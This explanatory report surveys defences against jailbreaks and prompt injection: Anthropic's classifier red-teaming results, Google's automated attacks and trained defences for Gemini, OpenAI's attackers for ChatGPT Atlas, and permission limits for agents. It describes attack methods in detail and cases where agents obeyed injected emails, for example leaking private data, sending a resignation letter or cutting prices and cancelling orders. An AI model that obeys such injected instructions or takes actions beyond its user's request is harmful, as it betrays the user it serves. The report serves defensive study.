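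In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced some of the remaining weaknesses to the separation between the input and output classifiers. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through a long input, or have the model answer in a code that looked harmless to a classifier reading only the output. The team's new "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the request.

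Running this classifier on all traffic took a lot of compute, so the team added a lighter first check and sent only suspicious conversations on for further checking. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations the protected model has already computed. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

Paid attackers tested each version. The table shows the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

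| System | Cost relative to previous generation | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals of live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower cost. Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, measured against the 0.38% reported in 2025. The drop is about a third when measured against the previous generation in the table, and the two-stage version refused less than the final one.

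The improvement in security is less certain. The final version had about a quarter of the previous generation's vulnerability rate, but this figure is based on a single discovery. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about 15% of the time. The two versions also protected different Claude models.

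No one found a universal jailbreak for the final version in roughly 1,700 hours of testing, but the two-stage version gives reason for caution. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls the two-stage version "production-grade" and reports that no attack obtained fully detailed answers to all eight questions. A footnote in the full paper adds that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

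### One policy and one set of harms

Anthropic's policy covers an unusually clear kind of harm. Few legitimate users need detailed help with chemical weapons, so a classifier can be strict about the subject without refusing many people. A business often has to allow some ordinary customer requests and refuse similar ones. The garden shop's assistant, for example, should discuss this spring's products but not next spring's, and should accept some excuses for a late return but not others. A classifier with a 0.05% refusal rate on Claude's traffic might refuse a far larger share of the shop's customers if trained on the shop's policy.

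The definition of a breach would also change. Anthropic tests for methods that get detailed answers to many questions, because making a weapon takes many steps, but one answer is enough to reveal the shop's secret. In other applications, some harms involve no forbidden subject. Mo and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes emails without the user's permission, which a guard trained on harmful content is unlikely to flag.

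*UniGuard* (2026) compares "policy-aware" guards, which apply a written policy, separately from guards that check agents' actions. A high score for detecting generally harmful prompts may be a poor indicator of how well a guard applies one company's rules.

The shop's developer could still use Anthropic's method by writing her own policy and generating examples that each rule permits and forbids. She could not use the probe if she rents her model through an interface that hides its activations. She would also need real customer questions for the test, because forbidden and permitted examples written by a language model may be easier to tell apart than real ones.

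## Automated attackers for AI agents: Gemini and ChatGPT Atlas

An agent can do harm without writing a forbidden word, for example by sending an ordinary email to the wrong person. Google and OpenAI have both built automated attackers that search for such failures in their own agents. Google published detailed results in 2025, but OpenAI's first account contained almost no figures.

### Judging actions instead of text

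Suppose the shop's owner asks her assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email. The email lists the prices of tulip bulbs, but it also contains an instruction for AI assistants to add "National Tulip Day" to the reader's calendar. The assistant has one tool for reading emails and another for creating calendar events.

The owner asked only for a summary, so the attack succeeds if the assistant creates the event.

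| What the assistant writes | What the calendar tool does | Did the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the prices | Nothing | No |
| A summary, with a note that the email contains an odd instruction | Nothing | No |
| A claim that it has added National Tulip Day | Nothing | No |
| A summary of the prices | Adds National Tulip Day | Yes |

An evaluator that read only the assistant's replies would miss the successful attack, because that reply looks perfect. It might also flag the third reply, which is false but changed nothing. The evaluator needs the record of tool calls. It also needs the owner's request, because the same tool call would have been correct if she had asked the assistant to add any dates in the email to her calendar.

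A program can check whether a tool ran and with what values, which avoids many of the errors that LLM judges make. The definition of success still matters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) counts an attack as successful only if Gemini calls the right tool with the user's actual private data. In the paper's tests, Gemini often addressed an email to the attacker but left a placeholder where the data belonged. These cases count as failed attacks, though few users would want their assistant to email a stranger even without private data.

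### Google's repeated tests

In one of Google's test scenarios, the user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and later in the conversation asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. The attacker controls that email and wants Gemini to send the number to an outside address, but doesn't know the number or what else the user has said. In another scenario, the attacker controls a shared calendar event. All the conversations and private details are invented.

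The automated attacker puts a candidate instruction in the email, runs Gemini on a batch of conversations and measures how close Gemini came to the unauthorised action. It then revises the instruction and repeats the process. Shi and colleagues used three search methods. TAP and Actor-Critic write ordinary sentences, while Beam Search adds strings of random text. NVIDIA also ran TAP against its ABC bot. The researchers then tested the instructions on conversations that the search hadn't used, and reported the success rate of the best one from each method. A high rate means that one email could work on many users.

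At least one attack method in every scenario succeeded in more than 70% of conversations with Gemini 2.0 Flash when it had no added defence. Creating a highly successful attack cost less than $10. The tests did not include the further guardrails in the public version of Gemini.

Google runs automated attacks on each new version of Gemini because people could not write attacks fast enough to keep up. By repeating the tests, Google also found that Gemini did not become more resistant as it became more capable. Versions that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

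### Eight defences against fixed and adaptive attacks

Shi and colleagues tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar scenario, where attacks on the undefended model succeeded up to 100% of the time. They used search to develop the fixed attacks against the undefended model, then reran it with each defence in place to develop the adaptive attacks. The table gives the highest attack success rate among the three search methods.

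| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | Shows the model examples of injections beforehand | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the retrieved text and tells the model not to trust instructions in it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the retrieved text, not to expose private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
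| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack has succeeded | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Has a separate model compare the response with the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Has a separate model compare the response with the user's request, without the retrieved text | 0.4% | 3.0% |

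Adaptive attacks did at least as well as fixed ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and search method. The much better results of two defences against adaptive attacks are misleading. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences remained vulnerable but gave the search a poor signal to follow. A real attacker can use whichever attack works, so the attack success rate to plan around for the retrieved-data classifier is 68.2% rather than 14.8%.

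The user-instruction classifier did best. It never reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can influence it only through Gemini's response. The attack was also easy to recognise, because sending out a passport number has nothing to do with summarising a meeting invitation. Other requests would be harder to check this way. If the shop's owner asked her assistant to pay a supplier's bill, the correct amount and account number would be in the text that the classifier can't see. Shi and colleagues also caution that the Warning and the classifiers probably benefit from the simplicity of the test, in which the attacker wants only one extra action.

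The Warning can also interfere with legitimate requests, such as asking the assistant to give the user's passport number to a travel agent. To measure how several other defences affect ordinary use, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 summarise spam emails that contained no injections. The retrieved-data classifier wrongly flagged 82.1% of the summaries from the Flash version and 31.1% from the larger Pro version. The classifier's underlying model was trained to detect unsafe content, so spam may have been an especially hard test for it. Self-reflection wrongly flagged none for Flash and 2% for Pro. Spotlighting and paraphrasing barely changed the quality of the summaries. In-context examples worked much better as a defence when they came after the retrieved email, but placing them there cut the quality score from 0.29 to as low as 0.12.

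*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study by researchers from several laboratories, also found that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Most injections on the public web are much cruder than these. @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026) reports that Google surveyed a large web archive and found pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A few sites made unsophisticated attempts to steal data. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to become more sophisticated. The archive contains hardly any social media and no private email, so the survey largely misses attacks there.

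### Training Gemini on the attacks

Google also used the automated attacker to train Gemini 2.5. A language model turned the successful attacks into thousands of varied ones. To get a safe response to each attack, the researchers added the Warning and used the user-instruction classifier to discard any response that still obeyed the attacker. Training on the remaining responses taught Gemini to ignore the injected instruction and finish the user's task. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

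The researchers then ran new adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 without any external defence.

| Scenario | Search method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

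The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, which Shi and colleagues describe as a reduction of about 47% (in percentage points). But an attacker can choose the best method, and TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The training therefore carried over to an unfamiliar tool for attacks that use random text, but hardly at all for TAP, the strongest attack in ordinary language.

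The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. The researchers think its greater capability probably made attacks written in ordinary language more effective, so the training may have helped more than the table shows.

Gemini 2.5 looked much more resistant when tested with old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used five tools that were absent from training. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance without the adaptive tests.

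Combining the training with the Warning worked better than either alone. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against the training alone (Gemini 2.5), 10.8% against the Warning alone (Gemini 2.0), and 6.2% against both (Gemini 2.5 with the Warning). Most of the protection in this test came from the Warning.

Google reports no noticeable loss of ordinary ability after the training. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, which put it level with other leading models. This is weak evidence about an agent, because the score doesn't show how the model would have done without the training or whether it has become reluctant to act on legitimate requests that involve private data.

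### OpenAI's attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

Atlas was a web browser with ChatGPT built in, which OpenAI launched in October 2025. In agent mode, the model could read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a blog post from that December, describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack this agent. The attacker works as follows:

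1. It proposes an injection, such as an email with hidden instructions.
2. A simulator runs the agent as if it had encountered the injection.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the injection and repeats the simulation several times before it submits a final attack.

The attacker also learns between attacks through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. PyRIT's multi-turn attacker adjusts to the target's replies, but OpenAI's can also use the agent's reasoning, which the company hides from its customers. This lets it find where the agent recognized a possible attack, as well as whether the attack failed. OpenAI hopes this advantage will help it find weaknesses before outsiders do.

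In the post's example, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send the chief executive a resignation letter. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email and followed its instructions, resigning on the user's behalf.

### What OpenAI changed after a finding

After the automated attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained the agent on attacks it had generated, prioritizing those that still worked, and sent the new version to all Atlas users in a security update. OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards around the model. Developers can use the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's prompt, or limits in the surrounding software. This process can begin before an attack has succeeded in real use, unlike Peng and colleagues' rapid response.

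OpenAI automated the search for attacks, but its post doesn't describe a program that chose among the defences. Staff presumably decided which safeguards to change and when to release the update. OpenAI also left some decisions to users, advising them to give the agent narrow tasks, keep it logged out of accounts it didn't need, and review the confirmation requests it made before sending an email or completing a purchase.

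The post gives no attack success rate before or after the update, no count of attacks found and no false block rate. Readers therefore can't tell how much the update reduced successful attacks or whether it made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. OpenAI also doesn't report a test with attacks from a different source. Dir.bg's *OpenAI признава*, a Bulgarian news report, adds that the updated agent detects and blocks the resignation attack, which shows only that OpenAI fixed an example it already had.

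### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker trained alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT‑Red earned a reward for each valid failure it caused. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so they could not do well by refusing everything.

GPT-Red found successful indirect injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios differed from those in its training. The post doesn't report how many attempts each side made, which could account for some of the difference.

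OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI kept the test settings out of the training, but GPT-Red generated both the training and test attacks, so a different attacker might succeed more often. The figure also excludes indirect injections, the main danger for a browsing agent. For those, OpenAI reports more than 97% accuracy on several tests of browsing and developer tools.

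According to The Decoder, a technology news site, about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still succeed against the new model, so the chance that at least one succeeds grows with repeated attempts. OpenAI reports that the training left normal capabilities intact and that it tested for excessive refusals, but gives no numbers for either claim.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported in July that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August and move its agentic browsing into the ChatGPT desktop app. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* attributes the closure to the difficulty of persuading people to change browsers, not to security. The risk remains, since an agent in the desktop app or a browser extension reads the same untrusted pages.

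### Google's synthetic web

Google has since built a larger testing ground for Chrome's browsing agent. *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes it as a closed imitation of the web with thousands of invented sites. Each run starts from the same clean state, so an order the agent places in one test can't affect the next. At any step of a task, engineers can insert a hostile instruction into a page's text, images or screen-reader labels.

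Much of the work went into making the sites convincing, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently, and the measured attack success rate may then be wrong for live use. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome's AI agents* (2026) reports that the engineers first selected each attack through a setting in the page's address, but models often noticed it, so the engineers moved it to a part of the request that leaves the address unchanged. The system generates more than 1,000 attack variants a day for each engineer, over 30 times what one could produce by hand. As with Fujitsu's count of vulnerabilities, the number of variants doesn't measure how many techniques they represent.

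Google also turns its human testers' findings into automated tests that run continuously, according to its *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. These tests can show that an old weakness has returned after an update. Finding new weaknesses still depends on people or on an automated attacker that searches for them.

### Limits that work when an attack goes undetected

A text filter has to recognise an attack to stop it, and this is getting harder. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. A filter may easily spot an order to ignore all previous instructions, but a plausible message from a fake supplier looks much like a real one. Google's Chrome team also considers it "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself", according to guidance quoted in Search Engine Journal's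 *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*.

Permission limits, such as the shop's read-only database account, avoid this problem. Suppose an email gets the garden shop's assistant to send the customer list to an outside address, and the filter doesn't recognise the wording.

| Defence | Does it stop the attack? | Cost in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | No | Blocks some harmless emails |
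| Sending only to approved addresses | Yes, unless the attacker controls one | The owner must approve each new contact |
| Confirmation before sending | Yes, if the owner notices the wrong recipient | Every email needs an extra step |
| No access to the customer list | Yes, since the assistant has no list to send | The assistant can't look up customers |

Chrome's agent combines several limits of this kind. According to Génération-NT's *Comment Chrome va-t-il sécuriser la navigation par IA ?*, the agent may only read some sites, while on others it may also act. A second model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. This model doesn't receive the web page's content, so hidden instructions can't reach it directly. The same is true of the user-instruction classifier in Google's tests. Chrome also asks for confirmation before a purchase. In the Gemini app, Google hands control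 of the browser to the user at sign-in pages, and fixed rules restrict which links the agent may open.

The last of these rules addresses a less obvious route, in which an agent leaks data just by opening a link with the data in its address. OpenAI has a safeguard against this too, but cautions that it doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop a site from trying to deceive the user.

A permission limit also has to be tight enough to block harmful actions. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that managed a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price the system allowed, and to cancel another customer's order. The price limit worked, but it was set far too low. Neither attack could have worked, however persuasive the message, if the software had rejected any price below cost and any cancellation that didn't come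 from the customer who placed the order.

Confirmation depends on the user's attention. Someone who approves 50 harmless requests a day may approve the next one without reading it, so Google tries not to interrupt Gemini's users during routine research. The request must also show enough detail. In the resignation example, a user who saw the full letter would probably have stopped the email. A request for permission to send an email, with no other detail, might have seemed normal because the user had just asked for help with one.

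The hardest cases are tasks that need the same access as the attack. Fortune (2025), reporting on the Atlas launch, describes a logged-out mode in which the agent had no account credentials. In that mode, the agent could not have sent the resignation letter from the user's account, but it also could not have set up the out-of-office reply. Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz, quoted by Dir.bg, says the risk depends on both an agent's autonomy and its access. When a task needs the inbox, a developer can still reduce the agent's autonomy, for example by letting it write drafts that only the user can send.
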